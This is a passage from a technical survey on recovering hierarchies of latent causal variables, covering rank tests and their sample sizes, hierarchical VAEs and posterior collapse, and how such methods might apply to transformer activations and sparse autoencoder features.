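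*Permutation-Based Rank Test in the Presence of Discretization* (Dong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) starts the sum at the correct term but gives the degrees of freedom as (p − r + 1)(q − r + 1). For a 2 by 2 block and r = 1, this formula gives 4 degrees of freedom instead of 1, which raises the threshold from 3.84 to 9.49.

### How many cases one test needs

The block {X1, X4} against {X2, X7} has rank 2, which showed that G is separate from L1. Its canonical correlations are c1 = 0.83 and c2 = 0.25, so a test of rank 1 has to detect that c2 is not zero. For 80% power at the 5% level with one degree of freedom, the sample size N times −ln(1 − c2²) must reach about (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.85. Here −ln(1 − c2²) is 0.063, so the test needs roughly 125 cases.

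If the arrows into the observed variables had coefficients of 0.5 instead of 0.9, the second canonical correlation would be only 0.046, and the same test would need about 3,700 cases, 30 times as many.

Extra levels have a similar effect. Suppose we add levels above G, keeping coefficients of 0.8 and four children per latent variable. Each new level adds two arrows to the path between the most distant observed variables, which multiplies their correlation by 0.64. The test that separates the root from one of its children becomes much harder.

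| Latent levels | Correlation across the root | Second canonical correlation | Cases for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 125 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 560 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.065 | 1,900 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.038 | 5,500 |

These figures use one observed variable for each position in the block, and averaging several descendants instead recovers much of the loss. With three latent levels, each child of the root has 12 observed descendants. Replacing every variable in the block with an average of six suitable descendants raises the second canonical correlation to 0.21 and reduces the required sample from 560 to about 175. This only works if the lower clusters are correct, because the researcher has to know which variables belong together.

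### From one wrong cluster to a wrong graph

The test's null hypothesis is that the rank is low. When the test fails to reject it, the search described earlier counts this as evidence of a cluster. A sample that is too small can therefore make variables with different parents look like a cluster.

In the running example, the first round tests 66 pairs, and 54 of them, such as {X1, X4}, combine variables with different parents. Using all ten other variables makes these tests more powerful than the 2 by 2 test. With coefficients of 0.5, each test reaches 80% power at about 750 cases, but at that sample size about 11 of the 54 mixed pairs would still pass as clusters on average.

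One such error can lead to more errors in the graph. If {X1, X4} passes, the algorithm merges it with the correct pairs that overlap it and places X1 to X6 under one latent variable. Later tests use all six as proxies for that variable, although they depend on two latent variables.

The algorithm's repair phase can't correct this error. It searches again among X1 to X6, L3 and L4, using X7 to X12 in place of L3 and L4. It therefore tests {X1, X4} against the same ten variables in the same sample and gets the same result. The repair phase addresses false clusters that would appear even if every rank were known exactly.

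Errors accumulate even when each test is rarely wrong. If 50 independent tests are each right 99% of the time, all 50 are right only about 60% of the time. Tests within one search share data, so they are not independent, and the true figure could be anywhere from 50% to 99%.

Tests on sets of four variables, such as tetrad tests, quickly become too numerous to run as variables are added. Twelve variables contain 495 such sets, while 16,384 variables, roughly half the number of features in one of the GPT-2 SAEs mentioned earlier, contain about 3·10^15. Checking all of these at a million tests per second would take about 95 years.

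### Recovery in simulations

Huang and colleagues simulated trees, measurement models (in which every latent variable has observed children), and more general hierarchies. They drew positive and negative coefficients with absolute values between 0.5 and 5, and noise variances between 1 and 5. They compared their algorithm with FOFC, the GIN search and a method that learns trees. The table shows the average share of true clusters that each method found in the general hierarchies with Gaussian noise.

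| Cases | Clusters counted | Huang and colleagues | FOFC | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Over observed variables | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 2,000 | Over all variables | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 5,000 | Over observed variables | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 5,000 | Over all variables | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | Over observed variables | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | Over all variables | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.35 |

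The baselines were at a disadvantage because FOFC can't represent a latent variable without observed children and GIN needs non-Gaussian noise. With uniform noise, GIN found 87% to 100% of the observed clusters in the measurement models and 79% to 99% in the trees. It still found only about half in the general hierarchies, where the rank method found 72% to 88%.

In the rank method's own simulations, the algorithm missed more than a quarter of all clusters even with 10,000 cases, although the simulated effects were strong. With midrange coefficients and noise, a child of the root shares 88% of its variance with the root, and a grandchild shares 98% with its parent. At these values, in a graph shaped like the running example, the 2 by 2 test would reach 80% power with about 45 cases. But some random draws produce weak or nearly proportional effects, and groups of several latent variables require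 larger blocks, so the power of one typical test is a poor guide to the accuracy of a whole search.

In the trees, the algorithm found every observed cluster at both 5,000 and 10,000 cases, but only 83% and 89% of all clusters, respectively. The missing clusters were therefore all at higher levels, so the algorithm can fail at upper levels even when the level below is correct.

Huang and colleagues also measured the share of entries that differed between the true and estimated tables of arrows. In the general hierarchies, this was about 10% for their method and 18% for the tree method, which found no clusters correctly. Most pairs of variables have no arrow between them, so a graph can score well on this measure while missing the hierarchy. The cluster measure can understate how much of a graph is right, because one misplaced variable makes the whole cluster count as wrong.

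### Adjusting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest for multiple tests, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 495 tests, a 5% level becomes 0.01%, and the test of {X1, X4} against {X2, X7} needs about 355 cases instead of 125 to keep 80% power.

This correction only limits how often the tests reject a low rank when the rank is in fact low. With the same sample, a stricter level also makes false clusters harder to reject, so more of them are accepted. To keep the chance of each kind of error below 5% over 495 tests as difficult as this one, every test would also need 99.99% power. That requires about 900 cases with coefficients of 0.9 and about 27,500 with coefficients of 0.5.

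A search can become fully reliable only if the test's significance level falls as the sample grows. At a fixed level of 5%, the test rejects one in twenty correct low ranks even in an enormous sample. *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models* used a level of 0.001 for FOFC in its simulations because many runs ended in an error at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

### Scoring whole graphs

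SALAD, the method in that paper, fits each candidate graph to the whole covariance matrix and keeps the graph with the best score, so a nearly vanishing determinant changes the scores only slightly.

In finite samples, SALAD chooses the graph with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty of ½·ln N per free parameter to the negative log-likelihood, a measure of misfit. In the running example, the graph with G has 28 free parameters, 16 for the arrows and 12 for the noise in the observed variables. Removing G and drawing all six arrows among L1 to L4 gives 30. The graph without G always fits at least as well, but its penalty is higher by ln N. In large samples, the probability that it scores lower by chance is about 1/N, or 0.1% with 1,000 cases. The criterion therefore becomes stricter as the sample grows, without anyone choosing a significance level.

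Counting parameters is harder when several latent variables have the same parents and children, because rotating them leaves the data unchanged. For a group of k such variables, SALAD subtracts k(k − 1)/2 from the count. The researchers prove that the resulting count is an upper bound and, after checking 10,000 simulated examples, conjecture that it is exact for the simplified graphs the method searches. They also acknowledge that the usual justification for BIC may not apply to latent variable models. Their theorem uses a different score and assumes that the covariances satisfy no equations beyond those the graph implies. This assumption is stronger than rank faithfulness, which rules out only extra rank constraints.

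They tested SALAD on small hierarchies with weaker effects than Huang and colleagues used. The F1 scores below are for links, ignoring direction.

| Cases | SALAD | Huang and colleagues | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

GIN received data with uniform noise, as it requires, while the other methods received Gaussian data. FOFC failed with an error in every run. SALAD's largest gain over the rank method came with 100 cases, which fits the explanation that most of the inaccuracy comes from early errors in small samples. But the experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because SALAD also uses the likelihood of the whole covariance matrix.

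The exact search was slower, taking about 16 minutes per hierarchy on 16 processors, while the rank method generally finished within one minute. For simpler models in which every latent variable has observed children, the exact search took 9 minutes with 10 observed variables and 45 minutes with 11. If each additional variable also multiplied the time by five, a search with 15 would take almost three weeks.

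For those simpler models, the researchers also offer a version that learns the arrows by continuous optimisation. It took about 14 minutes per run with 10 or 11 variables, and its F1 scores were 0.97 or higher. Because it can settle on a solution that isn't the best, they ran it from ten random starting points. They don't provide a continuous version for hierarchies.

### Answers on a coarse scale

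Bartlett's test also assumes Gaussian measurements, but a questionnaire may offer only "disagree", "neutral" and "agree". Dong and colleagues point out that the numbers assigned to such answers are arbitrary. Coding them as 1, 2 and 3 or as 1, 2 and 2.1 preserves their order but gives different covariances.

Even a sensible way of coding the data can change the rank of a covariance matrix. Suppose one Gaussian latent variable affects four Gaussian observed variables of variance 1, with coefficients of 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5. The covariance matrix between the first two and the last two has rows (0.81, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.25). Its determinant is 0, so its rank is 1. If the data record only whether each value is above average, the correlations become (0.60, 0.30) and (0.30, 0.16). The determinant is then 0.008 before rounding, so the rank is 2, although there is still only one latent variable.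 The second canonical correlation is only 0.015, so a test would detect the false rank only in a very large sample. In a larger example by Dong and colleagues, the rank rises from 1 to 3.

A researcher can instead estimate the correlations between the underlying continuous variables by maximum likelihood. These estimates vary more from sample to sample than correlations computed from continuous data, and Bartlett's test doesn't allow for the extra variation. For two unrelated variables, each split at its average, the variance of the estimate is about 2.5 times what the test assumes, so a test at the 5% level wrongly finds a relation about 21% of the time. In the example Dong and colleagues plot, most p-values are close to zero even though the hypothesis being tested is true.

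Their solution is a permutation test. With continuous data, it computes the pairs of weighted sums behind the canonical correlations and sets aside the first r pairs. If the rank is at most r, the remaining sums in one group are unrelated to those in the other. Shuffling the cases in one group therefore shows how large the statistic can become by chance. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a statistic at least as large as the original.

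With discretised data, the underlying values aren't available to shuffle. Dong and colleagues prove that suitably shuffling the discretised values still gives the correct distribution in large samples, provided the underlying variables are jointly Gaussian. In their simulations, the test kept the rate of false rejections near the chosen level, while existing tests did not.

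## Hierarchical variational autoencoders that ignore their upper layers

The theorems so far assume conditions on the graph. Many machine learning researchers have instead stacked layers of latent variables to build a hierarchy into a neural network, then trained the network to fit the data. If the trained layers matched the true ones, researchers would not need pure children or rank tests.

### The model and its training bound

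A variational autoencoder (VAE) has two networks. The decoder gives a distribution p(x | z) of the data x for each value of the latent variables z, which have a simple prior distribution p(z), usually a standard Gaussian. The encoder gives an approximation q(z | x) to the distribution of z given x. Training adjusts both networks to maximise a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

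The first term is high when the decoder can reconstruct x from the encoder's z. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the encoder's distribution from the prior, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. If the prior has mean 0 and variance 1 and the encoder's output for some image has mean 1 and variance 0.1, the divergence is 1.2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

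A hierarchical VAE has several layers, z1 to zL. The model draws the top layer zL from the prior, then draws each lower layer from a Gaussian whose mean and variance depend on the layer above, and finally draws x given z1. In the running example, z2 would be G and z1 would be L1 to L4 together. The bound has one KL term per layer, which compares the encoder's distribution for that layer with the one predicted from the layer above.

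### Why the bottom layer can be enough

Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017), in *Learning Hierarchical Features from Generative Models*, argue that a perfectly trained model of this kind doesn't need its upper layers. Averaged over the data, the bound equals

−H(data) − KL(data ‖ model) − average KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x)),

where H(data) is the entropy of the data and does not depend on the model. The argument then has four steps:

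1. Neither divergence can be negative, so the bound is highest when both are zero. The model then reproduces the data distribution, and the encoder gives the exact distribution of z given x.
2. The decoder p(x | z1) therefore matches the distribution of real data among cases with the same encoded z1.
3. Take a real x, draw z1 from the encoder, and draw a new x from the decoder. The new x also follows the data distribution.
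4. Repeating step 3 gives a Gibbs chain. If the chain is ergodic, meaning that it can get from any part of the data to any other, it converges to the data distribution from any starting point. It never uses z2 to zL.

The argument assumes that training reaches the global maximum, that the networks are flexible enough to make both divergences zero, that each layer depends only on the layer directly above, and that the chain is ergodic. Zhao and colleagues also prove a version for models with skip connections, in which a layer can depend on all the layers above it. There the chain has to draw all the latent layers from the encoder, so the proof shows only that the chain doesn't need the model's links between layers, and no longer that the bottom layer is enough.

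Even in the simpler case, a layer can be redundant for sampling and still carry information. In the running example, the chain alternates between drawing X1 to X12 and drawing L1 to L4, and never draws G. But the encoder's estimate of L1 also uses X4 to X12, because G makes L1 to L4 correlated in the model.

The chain can also be slow. Under the running example's equations, the average of the twelve observed variables has a correlation of 0.974 from one step to the next, so its correlation with its starting value takes about 175 steps to fall below 0.01. If the observed variables had noise variance 0.01 instead of 0.19, this would take about 4,000 steps. Drawing G, then L1 to L4, then the observed variables takes only one pass.

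Upper layers can go unused, however, if the layers below are flexible enough to replace them. Let s1 to s4 be independent standard Gaussian variables, and set L1 = s1 and L2 = 0.64·s1 + 0.77·s2, with similar equations for L3 and L4. L1 to L4 then have the same correlations as before. A decoder can include these equations, so that X4 = 0.58·s1 + 0.69·s2 + noise. The model now has s1 to s4 as its bottom layer and doesn't need G, but its likelihood is exactly the same. Maximum likelihood therefore cannot favour the version with G. The pure-child conditions would exclude the new version because X4 has two latent parents, but nothing in a standard VAE excludes it.

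### Posterior collapse

Posterior collapse occurs when a latent variable's distribution given the data x equals its prior, so the variable contains no information about the data. *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (Wang, Blei and Cunningham, 2023) proves that this happens exactly when the likelihood of the data, at the fitted parameters, is the same for every value of the latent variable, and calls such a variable non-identifiable. This sense of identifiability is narrower than the one used elsewhere in this subject, because it concerns one fitted model rather than whether all well-fitting models agree.

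Their main example has two levels. A binary variable selects one of two Gaussian clusters, the cluster produces a continuous variable, and a flexible function maps that variable to x. For 5,000 samples drawn from such a model with well-separated clusters, they describe two solutions that both maximise the likelihood. One has the true clusters. In the other, both clusters are the same standard Gaussian and the function alone produces the structure in the data, so the binary variable has collapsed. This result holds even with exact inference, so it does not depend on an imperfect encoder.

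Wang and colleagues propose a VAE whose decoder gives a different distribution for every value of z, which makes exact collapse impossible. A learned latent variable that affects the data may still not match the true one, because the rotation problem of factor analysis remains.

Researchers measure collapse by averaging each layer's KL term over the data. A value near zero means the layer encodes almost nothing about x beyond what the model already predicts from the layer above. Training can cause collapse even where a better solution exists. Sønderby, Raiko and colleagues (*Ladder Variational Autoencoders*, 2016) observed that units that became inactive early in training stayed inactive. They reduced the problem with a warm-up period that starts with the reconstruction term alone and gradually adds the KL term.

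Zhao and colleagues found a different failure in a three-layer VAE trained on images of digits. The model used its top layer but still had no visible hierarchy of features. When they varied the random noise in one layer and held it fixed in the others, nearly all the variation in the images came from the top layer.

### Ladders, skip connections and greater depth

An ordinary hierarchical VAE encodes from the bottom up, so information about the image reaches the top layer only through the noisy layers below. Sønderby and colleagues kept the generative model and changed the encoder. Their ladder VAE first runs a noise-free network from the image to every level. It then moves down from the top, at each layer combining information from the image with the generative model's prediction from the layer above.

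An ordinary VAE with five layers of 64, 32, 16, 8 and 4 latent variables was trained on handwritten digits, and all layers above the second collapsed. Batch normalisation (which rescales a network's internal values during training) and warm-up each activated one more layer. The ladder VAE used all five layers, and its top layer grouped the digits by class even though it was trained without labels.

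The bound improved from −87.49 nats for the best ordinary VAE to −85.23. A more accurate estimate of the log-likelihood improved only from −82.74 to −82.12, so most of the gain came from a better encoder rather than a better model of the digits.

The ladder VAE still ignored its upper layers when it was made deeper. In *BIVA*, Maaløe, Fraccaro and colleagues (2019) trained one with 15 layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and only the lowest seven layers were active. Every layer became active when they added skip connections from each layer to all those below it. Their full model, BIVA, also makes part of the bottom-up encoding random, which lets the encoder represent more complicated distributions.

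In *NVAE*, Vahdat and Kautz (2020) increased the depth to 30 groups of latent variables by changing the network's components and how the encoder expresses its output. In *Very Deep VAEs Generalize Autoregressive Models and Can Outperform Them on Images*, Child (2020) trained networks with up to 78 layers. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 in bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode each colour value. Lower is better.

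| Model | Latent layers or groups | Active | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder VAE | 15 | Lowest 7 | 3.60 |
| Ladder VAE with skip connections | 15 | All | 3.41 |
| BIVA | 15 | All | 3.12 |
| NVAE | 30 | All but one | 2.91 |
| Very deep VAE | 45 | No sign of collapse | 2.87 |

A 29-layer version of the ladder VAE with skip connections scored 3.45, slightly worse than the 15-layer version. But greater depth did help when Child isolated its effect by making some layers independent of one another, which reduced the depth without changing the number of parameters. On small ImageNet photographs, the loss fell from 4.30 at a depth of 3 to 3.95 at a depth of 48.

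This seems to conflict with the redundancy argument. Child replies that the Gibbs chain may take too long with thousands of latent variables, and that training may not reach the global maximum. The layers in these models are also simple Gaussians, so a single layer may be unable to represent what several can. Child leaves the apparent contradiction for future work to clarify.

Whether a layer collapses can depend on small engineering choices. In Child's 73-layer network, the top 45 layers were empty without residual connections in the top-down path. When the network had those connections but used a learned method to enlarge its low-resolution layers, the top 13 were empty. When it enlarged them by copying neighbouring values instead, no layer was empty. The images were the same each time, so the number of active layers does not measure how many levels the data have.

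Training can also be designed to spread information across the layers. Vahdat and Kautz balanced the KL terms between groups for roughly the first 25,000 training steps, then returned to the original bound. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024), a thesis that uses a related model with 21 groups, says such balancing is meant to put an equal amount of information in each group. When a model is trained this way, similar KL values across its layers are partly a result of the training method.

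### Whether the layers are levels of abstraction

Maaløe and colleagues offer some of the better evidence that upper layers contain something different from lower ones. A BIVA model trained on CIFAR-10 gave photographs of house numbers a better score than new CIFAR-10 photographs, 2.28 against 3.12 bits per dimension. When the encoder set only the top two layers and the model's own predictions filled in the rest, the order reversed, with 121 for the house numbers and 79 for CIFAR-10. The top layers therefore contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of picture. That information could be about objects, as Maaløe and colleagues suggest, but information about coarse layout would also distinguish them.

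For photographs of faces, Child found that the low-resolution layers, with under 1% of the latent variables, almost entirely determine the global features, and later layers fill in the detail. But Child designed the network to have few variables at low resolution near the top and many at high resolution near the bottom. The layers are ordered by spatial scale, and a coarse feature need not cause the finer ones.

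Recent textbooks and surveys still describe the layers as levels of abstraction. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) says that lower layers capture progressively finer structure, and *Generative Models* (2026) describes the architecture as having more abstract latents at higher layers. These are reasonable accounts of the design's purpose, but they aren't evidence of what a trained model has learned. *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs* (2025) criticises earlier work for using fixed architectures, and chooses how many latent variables each layer gets in order to improve abstraction and the detection of unfamiliar data.

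*λ-VAE* (2026) still calls collapse a well-documented failure and proposes a new remedy. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, derive a threshold for VAEs in general. The latents collapse when the decoder's noise variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix. That eigenvalue is about 7.3 in the running example, so the latents would collapse completely only if the noise variance were set extremely high.

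*Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) argues that hierarchies also make collapse more likely with each layer, because uncertainty about the latent variables passes upwards. The running example shows the same tendency on a small scale, since the observed variables determine G less precisely than they determine L1.

### Active layers and a good fit are not recovery

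Even if a deep VAE has no collapsed layers and fits the data perfectly, its latent variables may be just the pixel values in some order. Child's first theorem shows that a VAE with as many layers as the data have dimensions can copy one colour value into each layer and learn to predict each value from the earlier ones. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, that takes 3,072 layers. Such a VAE can fit the data as well as any model that generates images value by value.

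The recovery theorems exclude such solutions by restricting the links, the noise or the functions. A standard hierarchical VAE typically lets every variable in a layer depend on every variable in the layer above, so it does not guarantee pure children. The designer also chooses the number of layers and the number of variables in each, whereas a discovery method is supposed to find these numbers. Stacking layers alone therefore does not meet the theorems' structural conditions. Prashant and colleagues added a penalty to their VAE that encourages pure children.

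The best reply is that a model can be useful without being uniquely determined, and that a well-chosen architecture can steer training towards a sensible solution. Zhao and colleagues make this case themselves with the variational ladder autoencoder, which is a different model from the ladder VAE. Its latent variables are all independent in the prior. Some affect the image through a shallow network and others through a deeper one, on the assumption that more abstract features need more computation.

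In a model with three layers of two latent variables each, trained on handwritten digits, the bottom layer controlled stroke width, the middle layer digit width and tilt, and the top layer mostly which digit it was. The division was much clearer than in the paper's stacked VAE, although the evidence for this comes from looking at generated images.

However, the model has no arrows between its layers. Zeros are usually wider than ones, and a causal hierarchy might represent this with an arrow from the digit's identity to its width. In this model the two layers are independent, so the decoder has to produce the relation. Setting the middle layer to "wide" therefore makes zeros more common.

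The order of the layers also depends on the assumption about computation. For celebrity photographs, the bottom layer captured the ambient colour of the whole picture, presumably because a shallow network can change it. A very deep VAE, whose top layers cover the whole image at low resolution, could well encode ambient colour near the top.

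## What counts as an observed variable inside a transformer

To apply any of these theorems to a transformer, a researcher must first choose the observed variables. In psychology, test scores are the obvious choice, but a transformer has at least five candidates. Most of the theorems require that the observed variables are leaves of the graph and have independent noise, that each latent variable has enough pure children, and that there are many independent samples.

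| Observed variables | Leaves? | Independent noise? | Pure children? | One independent sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | No, they affect later tokens | Yes, in generated text | Possible for word counts | One document |
| Residual stream coordinates | Yes, within one layer | Depends on the choice of axes | Only if the axes happen to fit | One token from each document |
| SAE features at one layer | Yes | Not for all of them | Possible | One token from each document |
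| Features across layers | No | No | Mostly copies of one feature | One token from each document |
| Features across positions | No, unless the passages run separately | Only approximately | Possible | One document |

### Tokens

Suppose the observed variables are the tokens of a document, with X1 the first token, X2 the second, and so on. A language model generates text by drawing each token at random from its predicted probabilities, and these random draws supply independent noise. But the model reads each token before producing later ones, so tokens are not leaves of the causal graph. Dong and colleagues' method allows some arrows between observed variables, but here every token can affect every later one.

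A position also has no fixed meaning, since the seventh token may be a name in one document and a comma in another. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the probability table for two positions against two others has about 6·10^18 cells. Topic models avoid such large tables by counting how often each word occurs in a document and ignoring word order. Anchor words can then serve as pure children.

### Coordinates of the residual stream

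The 2,304 coordinates of an activation vector in the language model Gemma 2 2B depend on the axes chosen for the vector space, and so do the tetrads computed from them. This distinguishes the coordinates from test scores, which they otherwise seem to resemble, because each test exists separately.

Suppose we replace X1 and X4 in the running example with Y1 = (X1 + X4)/√2 and Y4 = (X1 − X4)/√2, which together contain the same information. The three tetrad products for X1, X2, X3 and X7 were all 0.420. With Y1 in place of X1, they are 0.487, 0.487 and 0.594, and with Y4 they are 0.107, 0.107 and 0. X2, X3, X5 and X6 no longer belong to any pure triple, so FOFC finds only L3 and L4.

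A random rotation of all twelve variables does more damage. Every pair then has rank 2 against the other ten, and the rank-based search finds only a group of four latent variables that affects everything, not G. If the noise variances differed, the rotation would also make the noise terms correlated.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* why the axes of a transformer's residual stream should be arbitrary. Each layer reads from the stream and writes to it through matrices, so if we rotate the stream and change these matrices to match, the network still computes the same function. The equivalence is exact if the normalisation treats all coordinates alike. When the researchers rotated such a model with 200 million parameters, its loss barely changed.

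Trained models do favour some axes, however. In a typical layer of Elhage and colleagues' ordinary model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the update for each weight separately. The follow-up *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* supports this explanation by finding no favoured axes in a small model trained with a simpler algorithm. Elhage and colleagues also trained models with random rotations between the stream and the layers, and these performed as well as the ordinary model. A coordinate can therefore stand out without being a pure child of any concept.

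### SAE features at one layer

SAE features are not tied to the network's axes, and a researcher can treat them as either latent or observed variables. The decoder models them as causes of the activation vector, so the vector's coordinates are the observed variables and the features are estimates of latent ones. The encoder computes the features from the vector, so a researcher can also treat them as observed leaves and look for a hierarchy above them.

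*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) includes sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features for the residual stream at every layer of Gemma 2 2B. This stream has 2,304 dimensions (*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, 2026). Each encoder computes σ(Wx + b), where x is the activation vector, W and b are learned, and σ is nonlinear.

Before σ is applied, the 16,384 outputs are weighted sums of 2,304 numbers plus constants. If x has covariance matrix Σ, the outputs have covariance matrix WΣWᵀ, which has rank at most 2,304. If we split the outputs into two halves of 8,192, the covariance block between them also has rank at most 2,304, so a rank test would find at most 2,304 latent variables separating the halves. This limit comes from the width of the residual stream and would be the same in an untrained network.

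Small blocks don't reach this limit, so individual tetrads can still be informative. But the limit rules out independent noise for all the outputs. If each output had its own noise, no weighted sum of them could have zero variance, so the covariance matrix would have rank 16,384. At most 2,304 of the outputs can have such noise.

The nonlinearity removes the rank limit but causes a different error. Suppose the activation is a single Gaussian number x with variance 1, and the encoder outputs are x, −x, x − 1 and −x − 1. The covariance block of the first two against the last two has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so its rank is correctly 1. If σ replaces negative values with zero, the rows become (0.125, −0.033) and (−0.033, 0.125). The rank is now 2, although x still determines all four features. The same error can arise with Gemma Scope's σ, JumpReLU, which is also nonlinear and sets every output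 below a learned threshold to zero.

Some SAEs use TopK, which keeps only the K largest outputs. One feature can then switch another off by pushing it out of the top K, even if the concepts they represent are unrelated. This creates dependence between the features that a causal search could mistake for a link between the concepts.

### Successive layers

Features from different layers are not leaves of the causal graph, because earlier features affect later ones. Features from two layers might still serve as two views of the same concepts, like two photographs of one face.

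But layers don't vary independently the way the lighting in separate photographs does. Once the input text is fixed, a transformer normally computes all its layers without randomness, and sampling happens only after the last one. If v1 is the state of an earlier layer at all positions and v2 is the state of a later one, then v2 = F(v1) for some function F. The most detailed quantity that can be computed from either view alone is then v2 itself, since applying F to v1 gives v2. Comparing the two layers therefore returns the entire later state without separating any part of it, just as comparing a photograph with an edited copy would not separate the face from the lighting, because both images share both.

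The later vector at a single position also depends on other positions, because attention moves information between them. But this information comes from the same text, so it is not independent noise.

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so much of a vector carries over to the next layer. Fernando and Guitchounts's *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) found that individual coordinates change fairly continuously from layer to layer. A cluster of similar features from several layers may therefore contain copies of one feature rather than different concepts with a common parent. Such clusters can help trace a feature through the network, but they don't add a level to the hierarchy.

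### Token positions

Two positions in a document are more promising views because they share the topic and the language but contain different words. However, attention can copy details from an earlier position into a later one, so they may also share a name that only the first passage mentioned. Running the network separately on each passage would prevent this copying, but the author wrote the second passage knowing the first, so some direct influence would remain in the text.

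*Towards Identifiability of Hierarchical Temporal Causal Representation Learning* (Li, Fu et al., 2025) shows that three conditionally independent observations can determine the joint distribution of a hierarchy of latent variables over time, but that a single time step is not enough. Three positions from one run of a transformer are generally not conditionally independent, because attention links them directly.

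*Priors in Time* (Lubana et al., 2026) divides each activation into a part that can be predicted from the context and a part that is new. This separates slowly changing information from quickly changing information. But the predictable part can also include copied details, so it is not necessarily what the positions share through a common cause.

Tokens from the same document are also not independent samples. Suppose each document has 1,024 tokens, and the quantity being averaged has a correlation of 0.1 between any two of them. An average over a million tokens is then only as precise as one over about 9,700 independent tokens. If Bartlett's rank test were run with a million as the sample size, its statistic would be roughly 100 times too large, so it would usually reject correct ranks. Lieberum and colleagues shuffle activations in batches of about a million during training, but shuffling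 doesn't remove the dependence between them.

### A linear model of concepts across positions

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, use the order of the tokens instead of treating them as separate cases. They model the activation vector x at token t as

x_t = A·z_t, with z_t = M·z_t + B1·z_(t−1) + ... + BL·z_(t−L) + ε_t.

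Here z contains the concepts, A turns them into an activation vector, M contains effects within one token, and each B contains effects from an earlier token. The effects in M form no cycles.

The main theorem assumes that the noise terms in ε are independent of one another and across tokens, and that at most one is Gaussian. There can be no more concepts than coordinates, A must have full column rank, BL must be invertible, and the process must be stable, so that past influences die out. Under these conditions, the theorem recovers the noise terms up to order and sign, but the concepts only up to an arbitrary invertible linear map. Song and colleagues acknowledge that recovering individual concepts requires further structure. An earlier version of the paper relied on a more general theorem, but the final version shows that one of that theorem's assumptions cannot hold in a linear model with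 same-token effects.

They then claim that individual concepts are recoverable under two further conditions. Each concept with same-token effects must affect at least one concept that no other concept affects, and the fitted M must be sparse. A small example contradicts this claim:

z1 = 0.5·(previous z1) + ε1
z2 = 0.4·z1 + 0.5·(previous z2) + ε2

Replacing z2 with w = z2 − 0.4·z1 gives w = 0.5·(previous w) + 0.2·(previous z1) + ε2. With a suitable change to A, this model produces the same activations, but its M is empty. Choosing the model with the sparsest M therefore selects the wrong concepts. Song and colleagues' training penalty, which sums the absolute coefficients in M and the B matrices, also favours the wrong model, whose penalty is 1.2 against 1.4 for the original. Requiring only the B matrices to be as sparse as possible would select the original model here, and they mention a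 version of their result that restricts those matrices.

In simulations with up to 1,024 dimensions, the linear method's estimates had an average correlation of about 0.9 with the true concepts. Two earlier methods for nonlinear models ran out of memory above 200 dimensions or failed beyond 16. This is good evidence that the linear method scales but weaker evidence that it recovers M, because each simulated concept had a same-token effect of 0.5 on the next, and a model that removed all these effects in the same way would still score about 0.87. In a separate simulation with three concepts, the estimated M and B closely matched the true ones, although two concepts carried over with a coefficient of 1, which violates the stability assumption.

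Song and colleagues then trained the model on 50 million tokens of activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. They turned off the usual shuffling and allowed effects from up to 20 tokens back. Most of their examples use 3,072 features, four times as many as the theorem allows. TopK also makes the encoder nonlinear.

The noise assumption can't hold exactly for so many concepts either. Once the preceding text is fixed, the next activation vector can take only as many values as there are tokens in the vocabulary. Sixteen independent noise terms with at least two values each have at least 65,536 combinations, more than a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce, so with that vocabulary the exact model could have at most 15 concepts.

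To test whether the model finds known relations, they used texts with predictable patterns, such as court decisions in which "APPEALS" comes before "AFFIRMED". They calculated a score by dividing the coefficient for the expected pair of features by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. The model scored 19.95 on legal text, 8.63 on XML and 2.66 on email, while a regression on the features of an ordinary SAE scored 0.54, 0.94 and 0.74 respectively. The method clearly makes these relations stand out, but part of the advantage may come from its sparsity penalty, which reduces the standard deviation by pushing other coefficients towards zero.

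They also applied the model to the 2,034 most frequently active features of a Gemma Scope SAE. That number is below the stream's width of 2,304, so the rank limit alone doesn't rule out independent noise. One relation they found runs from function definitions in computer code to variable definitions.

Neither this relation nor the legal one has to be a direct effect. "APPEALS" and "AFFIRMED" could both follow from a higher-level concept, such as the document being an appeal decision. But the model can't represent a concept that affects the activations only through other concepts, as G does in the running example. That concept's column in A would be all zeros, and the theorem requires A to have full column rank.

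## Causes of the text and features the network computes

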